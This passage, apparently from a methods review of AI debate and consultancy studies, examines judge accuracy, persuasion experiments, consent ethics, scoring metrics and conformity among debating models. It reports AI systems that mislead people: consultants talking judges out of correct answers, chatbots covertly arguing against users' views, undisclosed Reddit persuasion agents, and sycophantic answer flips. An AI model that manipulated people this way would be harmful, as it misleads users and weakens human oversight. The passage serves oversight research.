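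Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses. They removed people who failed the check or finished too quickly, and when too many people in a condition shared a prior belief, they removed some of those people at random. They do not report how many people they lost in each condition, so a reader can't rule out this kind of bias.

### Asking for an opinion before the debate

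Asking judges for their answers both before and after a debate shows how many corrected a mistake and how many abandoned a right answer. A verdict collected only afterwards doesn't show whether the debate influenced it. Researchers can also compare the judges' accuracy with that of a separate group that answers without seeing the debate, but this misses changes that cancel out. If 20 of 100 judges correct a mistake and another 20 abandon a right answer, accuracy stays the same and the debate seems to have had no influence.

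Asking participants for their opinion before a debate can affect their final answer. People who have stated an opinion may defend it, or focus on the point they were asked about as they read the debate. Others may guess what the researcher hopes to see. To measure this effect, a researcher can ask only a random half of the participants for a prior opinion and compare the final answers of the two halves.

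A control group that answers twice without hearing any argument shows how much answers change on their own. Hackenburg and colleagues used a neutral-chat group for this, but Carro and colleagues had no such group.

### Debate and consultancy with human judges

Carro and colleagues collected their 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, with ten subtopics each. For the topic of supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether they thought people had built aircraft that can reliably fly at or above the speed of sound. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, constraining an existing market, or that it paid for exploratory research and gave up on the idea. Someone who thinks no such aircraft has flown will tend to pick the false statement about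 research.

In the debate condition, participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In another condition, they read the debate and then answered a question about a different subtopic of the same topic, to test whether the correction carried over. In the consultancy condition, they exchanged messages with a single copy of the model that defended an assigned statement.

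| Protocol | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, then a different subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 11 | 18 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 18 | 16 |

The gain after debate is statistically significant (p = .028, corrected for the number of tests). The test includes only people who changed their answer, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 19 to 4. The changes in the other two conditions are not significant. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

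### Did debate beat consultancy?

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and that consultancy does not. This describes each group correctly, but it doesn't show that the groups differ. If one method raises accuracy by 10 points and another by 6, each with a margin of error of 9 points, only the first gain is significant. Yet the difference between the two gains is 4 points with a margin of error of about 13, so it is not significant.

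The paper names tests for comparing protocols, but for single human judges it reports only the comparison between the two debate conditions. Readers can calculate the missing comparison between debate and consultancy because the percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of people. After debate, 53 of 92 people were right, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy. The difference is 9 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24, so it could easily be chance. The difference is larger when comparing changes in accuracy, which rose by 16.3 points after debate and fell by 2.5 after consultancy. That is a difference of 19 points, with an interval from about 1 to 36, which just excludes zero before any correction for multiple tests.

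The two comparisons disagree because the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more mistakes to correct. Splitting people by their first answer adjusts for this difference. Among those who started out wrong, 19 of 54 (35%) switched to the right answer after a debate and 16 of 39 (41%) after a consultancy, so debate was no better at correcting mistakes. Its advantage was among those who started out right, where only 4 of 38 (11%) abandoned the right answer after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 (44%) after a consultancy. If half the people in each group had started out right, these rates would give a final accuracy of 62% for debate and 49% for consultancy, with an interval for the difference from roughly 0 to 27 points.

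The data therefore lean towards debate, mainly because it protected people from a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But the evidence is thin. The conditions also differed in pay and in whether participants could ask questions, and 53 correct answers out of 92 is not reliably better than chance.

### Panels of judges

In another condition, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes, with one of the researchers as a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, but the increase was not significant after correction. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%. Other participants discussed the debate with two models, each defending one of the statements. Their accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but neither increase was significant. In both conditions,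 discussion made people more confident but not reliably more accurate.

The highest scores came from simulated votes. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people in the debate and discussion conditions who had read the same debate, then counted each group's majority. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains are significant, but counting by majority magnifies small shifts in opinion. Of the 216 people in these groups, 43 moved to the right answer and 15 moved away from it, a net gain of 13 points among individuals, compared with 19 points among majorities. Because the votes reuse judgments from the other conditions, they are not independent evidence that debate helps.

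### Judges with strong prior beliefs

Rahman and colleagues had 68 judges assess 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to both reliable and misleading sources, and judges could question them in both protocols. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues tested the 10-point difference in final accuracy directly and found it significant.

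However, all the consultancies took place before the debates. The researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, based on their thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning. The debate judges were therefore more careful as a group, and they had already had practice. They knew little more about COVID-19 than the full group, since accuracy before the sessions was almost the same, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Giving every judge both protocols in random order would have avoided this problem.

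Debate led consultancy by 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and by 4.7 points among sceptics, and only the larger lead was significant. A direct test of whether the lead depends on prior belief gave p = 0.13, so the apparent greater benefit to mainstream judges may be due to chance.

As in Carro and colleagues' study, much of the harm from consultancy came from consultants persuading people to abandon correct answers. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer in only 49% of sessions.

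### When people simply defer

Human judges can also score well without scrutinising a model's answers. Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported that people chatting with a model answered difficult questions better than either did alone, and attributed this partly to participants' cross-examining the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

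A person who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows. Together they score 40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%, which is 82%. But the person has caught none of the model's errors on the questions they could not answer alone, and those are the questions for which supervisors need help.

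The reanalysis is only indirect evidence of deference, since harder questions may both take more messages and lead to more mistakes. The pattern was also absent in questions about long stories. Recchia and colleagues think the strategy would not have worked there because people had no time to read the whole story.

In one experiment, 106 British freelancers answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They gave a probability before seeing any help, again after reading GPT-4's answer, and once more after about 20 minutes of online research. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. A random half also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up. That half got 73% right, and the other half got 74%. GPT-4 got 75% right, so participants would have done just as well by accepting all its answers.

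The middle measurement shows the effect of the research. On average, people became more confident in the model's answer after looking into it, even when the answer was wrong. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as a sign that it was right.

Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing new methods with open consultancy. They knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy. The studies by Carro and Rahman do not provide such a test, because their consultants could not choose which answer to defend.

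### Measuring attitude change in conversation

In persuasion studies, the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison group. Hackenburg and colleagues used a neutral chat, which separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of chatting. Google DeepMind gave its control group static information cards, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, so its comparison measures what a conversation adds to reading. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found models more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but a model could achieve that and still be no more persuasive than an information card.

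The outcome scale also matters, because an average shift of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100 could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people reversed their view. A yes-or-no measure counts only people who switch sides. Hackenburg and colleagues report both measures. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

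Stated opinions may not lead to action, so the same team let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21p over the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7p.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Of about 4,000 people, 2,782 rated the policies again. Among them, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Follow-ups can mislead if one condition loses more people than another, but similar shares of the AI and human groups returned. Earlier experiments had found slower fading, with about half the effect remaining after a month in Britain and a third in the United States, according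 to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants had agreed to have them for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

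The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. The open conversation guaranteed a discussion of the policy, while the covert condition depended on users raising it, so the result does not show that covert arguments are weaker than open ones. A survey experiment measures how much a model persuades people who discuss the subject with it, and the field experiment also takes into account how rarely people do so.

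### Consent, deception and debriefing

Before recruiting anyone, researchers normally submit their plan to an ethics committee. Participants then read what the study involves, how the researchers will use their data and how to withdraw. Researchers must decide how much to reveal at this point, because the information can change the result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested. A researcher who explains everything in advance will therefore measure a smaller effect than one who doesn't.

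A common compromise is to tell participants that they will talk to an AI, but not what the hypothesis is or which condition they are in. The researchers who ran the election experiments covered by Vanguard did this. Carro and colleagues obtained ethics approval and consent, but did not tell participants in their discussion rooms whether the other members were people or models. This omission may also have affected the result, because people may defer more or less to a model than to another person.

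Experiments on people who have not agreed to take part are much harder to defend. Researchers at the University of Zurich had models post in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The researchers had preregistered the study, which makes an analysis more credible but does not protect participants. The forum's moderators objected to what they called an unauthorized experiment, and the team abandoned it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics of the experiment's covert agents.

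A debriefing at the end of a study tells participants what the researchers withheld and corrects anything false. Judged debates need one as much as persuasion studies do, because one side of every debate argues for a wrong answer. Corrections seem to work. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. The models could both raise and lower belief, and a later correction reversed the increase. Correcting participants immediately would spoil a follow-up survey, but waiting until after the survey would leave them misinformed for months. If the falsehood is harmful, it is safer to measure only the immediate effect and then correct it at once.

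### When a model can stand in for a person

Carro and colleagues also had eight models judge their debates, collecting more than 75,000 judgments. The five stronger models were already mostly correct before reading the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. The other four showed no significant change, though Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. All three small open models got worse, but only Gemma-3-4B's decline was significant, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of that decline came from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the case for the correct statement came first and 27.3% when it came second.

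Panels of models did little better. Seven copies of Claude were no more accurate than three, and forcing three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy only in panels of seven that used different models with a mix of fictional personal backgrounds, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

The researchers instructed models to hold false beliefs in order to imitate people who hold them. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% correct before a debate to 8.1% after it, whereas people who held the false belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. Other models responded differently from Claude, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rising from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models were prompted to answer from the assigned belief but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model balanced these two instructions.

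Rahman and colleagues tried to imitate individual human judges by giving GPT-4o each judge's age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs. After debates, these personas were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the people, and gave the same verdict as their human counterparts 66% of the time. Two judges with those accuracies would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the personas imitated their counterparts poorly.

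Model judges are the right choice when models will do the judging in practice, as in training. They are also useful in pilot studies, where they can reveal faulty prompts or an advantage for the first speaker before the researcher pays any people. They cannot replace people in a study of human attention, prior beliefs or opinion change. If the claim is about human accuracy, a researcher can use models to judge most of the debates, but should have people judge a random sample and check that debate's lead over consultancy is similar for human and model judges. Similar accuracy alone does not show that a model judges as people do. Without a persona, GPT-4o scored 69.8% after debates, almost the same as the human judges, but disagreed with them on about a third of the claims.

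## Measuring verdicts and changed answers

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It does not distinguish between the two kinds of mistake a judge can make when deciding whether to approve or reject a proposed answer. A *false acceptance* is approving a wrong answer, and a *false rejection* is rejecting a right one.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose two judges evaluate the same 100 proposed answers, 70 of which are right. One judge accepts all 100. The other accepts 52 of the right answers and rejects 18 of the wrong ones.

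| | Accepts everything | Checks the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 | 52 |
| Right answers rejected (false rejections) | 0 | 18 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false acceptances) | 30 | 12 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| F1 for right answers | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.67 |

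F1 combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, with recall, the share of right answers that the judge accepts. It equals twice the number of right answers accepted, divided by that same doubled number plus the number of mistakes. For the second judge this is 104 / (104 + 12 + 18), or 0.78. The first judge, who accepts everything, scores higher, at 0.82, because F1 does not count wrong answers that are correctly rejected. Macro-F1 corrects this by averaging F1 with a second F1 calculated for the wrong answers, which for the second judge is 36 / (36 + 12 + 18), or 0.55. The first judge scores zero on this second F1, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer.

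Macro-F1 still depends on how many of the answers are right. If 90 of the 100 were right, and the second judge accepted the same share of right answers and rejected the same share of wrong ones as before, its macro-F1 would fall from 0.66 to 0.57. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging these two shares. The average would stay at 0.67.

Their argument is about judges that researchers use to compare models. The second judge accepts 74% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a difference of 34 points. If one model is right 10 points more often than another, this judge will accept its answers only 3.4 points more often. Judges with higher balanced accuracy shrink such differences less. But balanced accuracy treats false acceptances and false rejections as equally serious, which they may not be. In training, a false acceptance rewards bad reasoning,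 while a false rejection only withholds a reward, so it is safer to publish both error rates alongside any summary score.

*VeRA* (2026) compared a single judge with a debate system on classifying 195 candidate answers to 58 problems. Only 58 of the candidates were right. A single GPT-5.2 judge accepted an average of 24.7 wrong answers per run and rejected 27.7 right ones. Its accuracy was 73%, only slightly better than the 70% from rejecting every answer. A system in which models debated each candidate reduced false acceptances to 3.0 and false rejections to 21.0, for an accuracy of 88%, but it still rejected more than a third of the right answers. It also used up to 25 model calls per candidate instead of one, so the gain may come from the extra checking rather than the exchange of arguments.

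### Verdicts before and after a debate

If judges answer the question before the debate as well as after it, a researcher can group them by their first answer. In this invented example, 100 judges answer twice.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, with 35% of the initially wrong judges correcting themselves and 10% of the initially right judges giving up the right answer. These two rates are more informative than the change in accuracy because they can be applied to other judges. At the same rates, a group that starts out 90% right would gain 3.5 correct judges in 100 and lose 9, so its accuracy would fall to 84.5%. Accuracy would stay the same in a group that starts out about 78% right.

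The same debates could therefore help weak judges and harm strong ones even if both read them in the same way. Part of the pattern that Kenton and colleagues found in 2024, when the weakest judge gained from debates on text questions with nothing hidden and the strongest lost, could arise like this. (The rates need not stay constant in practice, since a strong judge may be harder to mislead.)

When a question has more than two possible answers, the table needs another entry for judges who switch from one wrong answer to another. These switches count as changed answers but don't affect accuracy.

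### How sure the judge is

A judge can also state the probability that an answer is right. The judge is well *calibrated* if about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are right, and likewise for other values. To check calibration, a researcher groups the verdicts by stated probability and works out the share of right answers in each group.

The Brier score condenses this into one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is one if the answer was right and zero if it was wrong. Lower is better. A judge who says 50% every time scores 0.25. If seven of ten answers are right and the judge gives 90% to all ten, the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10, which is also 0.25, because the overconfidence cancels the benefit of knowing that most answers were right. Giving 70% to all ten would score 0.21.

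That last judge is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose another judge gives 90% to half of the answers and 50% to the rest, and 90% of the first group and 50% of the second turn out to be right. This judge is equally well calibrated but scores 0.17, because it gives higher probabilities to the answers that are more often right. The Brier score combines calibration with this ability to separate answers, so a calibration table is needed to tell the two apart.

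If Carro and colleagues' confidence ratings were probabilities, people were overconfident by 24 points after consultancy and by about 10 after debate. But a confidence rating is a probability only if the question defines it as one. Someone guessing between two answers should enter 50 on a probability scale, but might enter 0 on a confidence scale.

Model judges sometimes give probabilities that don't add up to one, or no verdict at all. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts these cases as errors when measuring accuracy, excludes them from the probability scores, and never retries them. The exclusion can make a judge that gives invalid verdicts on hard questions look better calibrated than it is, so studies should report the number of invalid verdicts alongside the Brier score.

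### Answers that change without any influence

Most group debates have no judge, so researchers look at whether the models change their answers and end up agreeing. But a model may change its answer simply because someone asks again, so a change doesn't prove that the exchange had an effect. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to give one reason why its answer might be wrong and then to keep or change the answer. It changed all 127 answers, including 66 that had been right, without seeing another model's view. Hu and colleagues can't tell whether the model changed its answers because of the challenge or merely followed the format of the prompt, which asked for an objection first.

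Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens in a group debate. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Eight of those questions had no second-round records, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 answers. Each copy then answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time.

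| Condition | What the copy saw of the other four | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Nothing | 37.0% |
| Stance only | Their answers | 46.9% |
| Full reasoning | Their answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

If the study had included only the last condition, the exchange would seem to have changed half of the answers. But in the first condition, 37% of answers changed with no input from peers.

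To isolate the influence of peers, Hao and colleagues set aside the 1,923 answers that changed under self-reflection. In 960 of the remaining 3,277 cases, the copy switched to a peer's answer when it saw the others' stances. They call this *strict conformity*, and its rate is 29.3% (95% interval 27.5% to 31.2%, from resampling whole questions). Another 487 answers changed only when the copy read the others' reasoning, and 1,687 never changed. The other 143 fit none of these patterns, for instance because the copy switched to an answer that no peer had given.

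The 37% figure depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. With the same method, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers under self-reflection and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it could see its peers' answers, so subtracting its self-reflection rate would give peers a negative influence. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

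Strict conformity also doesn't prove that peers influenced any particular answer. Each answer went through self-reflection only once, and some of the 960 might have changed on a second attempt without peers. Answers that did change during self-reflection might also have yielded to peers. Repeating the self-reflection condition several times would show how large this error is.

### Corrections, new errors and the final vote

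A change towards a peer can be an improvement or a mistake, so Hao and colleagues also sorted the changes by direction.

| When the answer changed | Total | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under self-reflection | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| On seeing peers' answers (strict conformity) | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only on reading peers' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

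Self-reflection produced a net gain of 275 right answers, and strict conformity a net gain of 54. Answers that changed only after a copy read its peers' reasoning showed a net loss of 20, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Conformity corrected few mistakes, partly because many of the copies that were wrong had no correct peer to follow. These copies gave 891 of the 1,811 wrong answers that remained after self-reflection. Where a correct peer existed, copies switched to the right answer more often than others switched away from it (about 33% versus 24%, after Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers backed the first answer). In a separate test, copies that had started out wrong saw four constructed peer answers, and their accuracy rose from 6% when no peer was correct to 14% with one correct peer, 61% with two and 89% with three.

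None of this made the group's final answers more accurate. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.2% after self-reflection and 45.9% after full reasoning, but the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Compared with self-reflection, full reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong. When one copy corrects its answer, the group benefits only if that changes the majority answer, which can't happen if the majority is already right. Full reasoning also used 57% more tokens, about 7,000 per question compared with 4,500.

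The result comes from identical copies of one model that exchanged views once on multiple-choice questions. Different models or several rounds might produce better results. In Hao and colleagues' other tests, with different models and question sets, corrections were always at least as common as new errors, but the margins were too small to rule out chance.

### Debate or just voting?

A group debate could raise accuracy both by supplying several answers to choose from and by letting models exchange views. Comparing the debate with a single model cannot separate these two effects. The arithmetic gain that Du and colleagues found, for example, is over a single copy of the model. To find out what the exchange adds, a researcher has to compare the debate's result with a majority vote of the models' first answers, given before any model has read another's.

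Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, did this with five copies of each of two small models on seven tests.

| Average accuracy over seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine debate formats | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote of five, without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The averages make the result for Qwen look more general than it is. Qwen's best debate format scored 76% on simple arithmetic, compared with 99% for voting, and also trailed on school mathematics. On the other five tests, the same format averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. Llama did better with voting even excluding the two mathematics tests. In another test on medical questions, where each copy played a different role, such as doctor or psychologist, the best debates reached 84% and voting 82%.

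Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model of debate. Each copy has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, each copy adds one to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer, including itself. Suppose five copies each start with a weight of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of their five answers will be right, so the new weights will average 9 and 6, which still gives a 60% chance of being right. A particular debate may drift towards the right answer or away from it, but the average doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A majority vote on the five first answers, however, is right 68% of the time if the copies err independently.

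The weak point is the assumption that every answer counts equally, however good the argument for it. Supporters of debate expect sound arguments to persuade more often than unsound ones, and if they do, average accuracy should rise. Average accuracy stayed nearly flat in Choi and colleagues' own experiments. It rose by 3.7 points between self-reflection and full reasoning in the later GPT-4o study, but the vote was no more accurate.

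Choi and colleagues also tested what would happen if right answers did have an advantage. They locked a copy's answer as soon as it was correct, which raised average accuracy in five-round debates with Qwen from about 71% to 83%. This requires knowing the correct answers in advance. Two versions that used the majority's answer instead reached about 76%, roughly the same as a vote taken before any debate.

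### Matching the computing budget

For a fair comparison, the vote should also use as many tokens as the debate. Hao and colleagues compared a full debate, which used 7,000 tokens, with a vote of five independent answers. One answer used 700 tokens, so a vote of ten would have matched the debate.

Hu and colleagues limited each method to 960 generated tokens per question. Two small models answered 300 MuSiQue questions, which require combining several facts from a text, and 150 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a moderator then gave the answer.

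| Model and test | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MuSiQue | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Voting came first twice, and debate and the single answer came first once each. Some of these differences have little to do with voting or debating. The single answers used temperature 0 and the votes used 0.7, and Ministral's arithmetic sometimes went wrong at the higher temperature. The debaters' opening statements on GSM8K were limited to 192 tokens, which may have been too few to work through a problem.

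Methods given the same limit can also use different amounts of computing. On MuSiQue, Llama's three votes together generated a median of 26 tokens, while its debates generated a median of 518. Because every call also rereads the source text, a debate with seven calls used about 2.4 times as much computing as a vote with three. Debate's only win in the table therefore came with more computing. A vote with seven calls would have matched debate's number of calls.

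The 3.4-point win is the net result of changes in both directions. Compared with voting, Llama's debates fixed 47 answers and spoiled 37. Debate fixed 16 answers and spoiled 2 when all three votes differed, and fixed 31 and spoiled 35 when at least two agreed. This suggests saving debate for questions where all three votes differ, though that would give up the other 31 fixes. A rule that did this beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain was distinguishable from chance.

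### Indicators of giving way

Several indicators try to capture whether models give in too easily.

| Indicator | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement collapse rate | Disputes with at least one right answer that do not end in unanimous agreement on it | Whether the dispute ended in error or stayed open |
| Negative agreement rate | Disputes with at least one right answer where nobody holds it a round later | Corrections of wrong answers |
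| Turn of flip | Turns a model keeps its position before first departing from it | Whether it had a reason, and whether it returned |
| Number of flips | Changes of position over the whole conversation | Which position it ended with |

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first two. Suppose 100 disputes begin with at least one model holding the right answer. Forty end in agreement on that answer, 25 end in agreement on a wrong answer, and 35 remain unresolved. The disagreement collapse rate is 60% because it counts the unresolved disputes as well as the 25 that collapsed in the ordinary sense. A majority vote might still settle some of the unresolved disputes correctly.

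This makes the rate hard to compare between formats. When two copies of Qwen3-32B debated common-sense questions, the rate was 82%. When a judge had to pick one of their answers, the rate fell to 41%, because no dispute could end unresolved. Accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 86.7%.

Yao and colleagues blame excessive agreeableness, or *sycophancy*, for the failures. GPT-5-mini rated how far each model echoed the others, and the ratings correlated closely with the negative agreement rate (r = 0.90). But GPT-5-mini was asked specifically about answers changed to match other models, so part of the correlation comes from overlap between the two measures. Their experiments with assigned personalities are more informative. Debates went worst when most of the models were highly agreeable, and a mix of agreeable and independent models often did best.

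*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYCON Bench, a test of sycophancy in conversation that measures turn of flip and number of flips. In its debate setting, a model must defend an assigned position on one of 100 contested questions for five turns. After each of the first four turns, the user replies with the same sentence of disagreement, without giving a reason. GPT-4o labels each answer, and anything other than support for the position counts as a departure. A model that holds for two turns, departs, returns and departs again has a turn of flip of 2 and three flips.

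The smallest Qwen2.5 model held its position for an average of 0.83 turns (its "turn of flip") and flipped 2.63 times, while o3-mini held for 4.97 turns and flipped 0.01 times. GPT-4o's labels matched human ones in 98% of the debate cases checked. But the models' scores depend heavily on the prompt. Having the small Qwen model reason as a person called Andrew raised its turn of flip to 4.02. Researchers still use both turn of flip and number of flips, for example in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026).

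### Separating good reasons from bad ones

These indicators count a justified change of mind as a failure. This matters little in SYCON Bench's debate setting, because the user never offers a reason to change. It is a serious fault in a real debate, where the point is to change one's mind for good reasons.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested this by applying SYCON Bench's method to 55 conversations in which the user produces valid new evidence partway through. The method recorded a flip in 25 of them. A model judge applying their own scoring rules found nothing wrong with 14 of the 25, and faulted the other 11 for reasons unrelated to the change of position. It also faulted nine conversations without a flip, in which the model had accommodated the user while formally keeping to its side. (SYCON Bench assigns a position in advance. Here the model's first answer had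 to serve instead, so the method was working outside its intended setting.)

Even identifying a change can be difficult. Pulipaka and colleagues had both GPT-4o and Gemini 3.8 Flash grade the answers from 400 exchanges in which a user challenged a factual answer. GPT-4o found 93 changes between right and wrong and Gemini found 40, but they agreed on only 29.

Reducing the number of changed answers does not necessarily improve accuracy. Hao and colleagues selected the 20% of cases in which a copy was most likely to adopt a peer's answer and prompted those copies to think independently. Harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points and useful adoptions by 2.1 points, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

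A better design gives the model good and bad reasons in separate conditions. One FIGS example concerns a team lead who believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model responds that the missed deadline alone doesn't prove intent. It should keep that position if the user only insists, but change it if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to holding back work. Pulipaka and colleagues score the two situations under separate rules.

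Suppose a researcher runs 100 conversations of each kind with three models.

| Model | Changes for a good reason | Changes under mere insistence | Total changes | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Compliant | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Discerning | 80 | 15 | 95 | 82.5% |

Ranking the models by how rarely they change their answers would put the stubborn model first. The last column again shows balanced accuracy, this time calculated from changes of position instead of verdicts. All of the stubborn model's errors are false rejections, while all of the compliant model's are false acceptances.

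In group debates, Hao and colleagues ran the half of this design that uses bad reasons. They told a model that it had given the right answer, then showed it one peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64% of cases when it saw the answer alone, in 78% when the answer came with generic text that solved nothing, and in 87% when it came with a plausible but false argument. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 20%, 12% and 37%, so the generic text made that model less likely to adopt the wrong answer. These rates do not describe ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, and the longer messages may have persuaded partly by their length.

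The other half would start the model from a wrong answer and show it a peer with a sound argument of the same length. Each half also needs a condition without peers, to show how many answers would have changed anyway. To find out whether a model conceded a point or rebutted it before changing its answer, the researcher has to code the transcript. If a question has a known answer, the researcher can check each argument against a worked solution. Moral dilemmas and policy questions have no such solution, so someone first has to judge which arguments are good.

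## Measuring the quality of arguments

People may call an argument good because it is sound, persuades its audience, helps to settle a disagreement, or has a true conclusion. A study that measures one of these qualities has not measured the others.

A sound argument has true premises, and its conclusion follows from them. The invented physics study asks whether a full glass overflows when its ice melts. "Melting adds water to a full glass, so it overflows" may persuade many people, but the conclusion is false. "Cold water takes up less room, so it doesn't overflow" gives a bad reason for a true conclusion. "The ice displaces its own weight of water, and the meltwater weighs the same, so the level doesn't change" is sound, but the other side may still want to know where the added water went. To settle the disagreement, the speaker has to explain that the meltwater only fills the space the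 ice took up below the surface.

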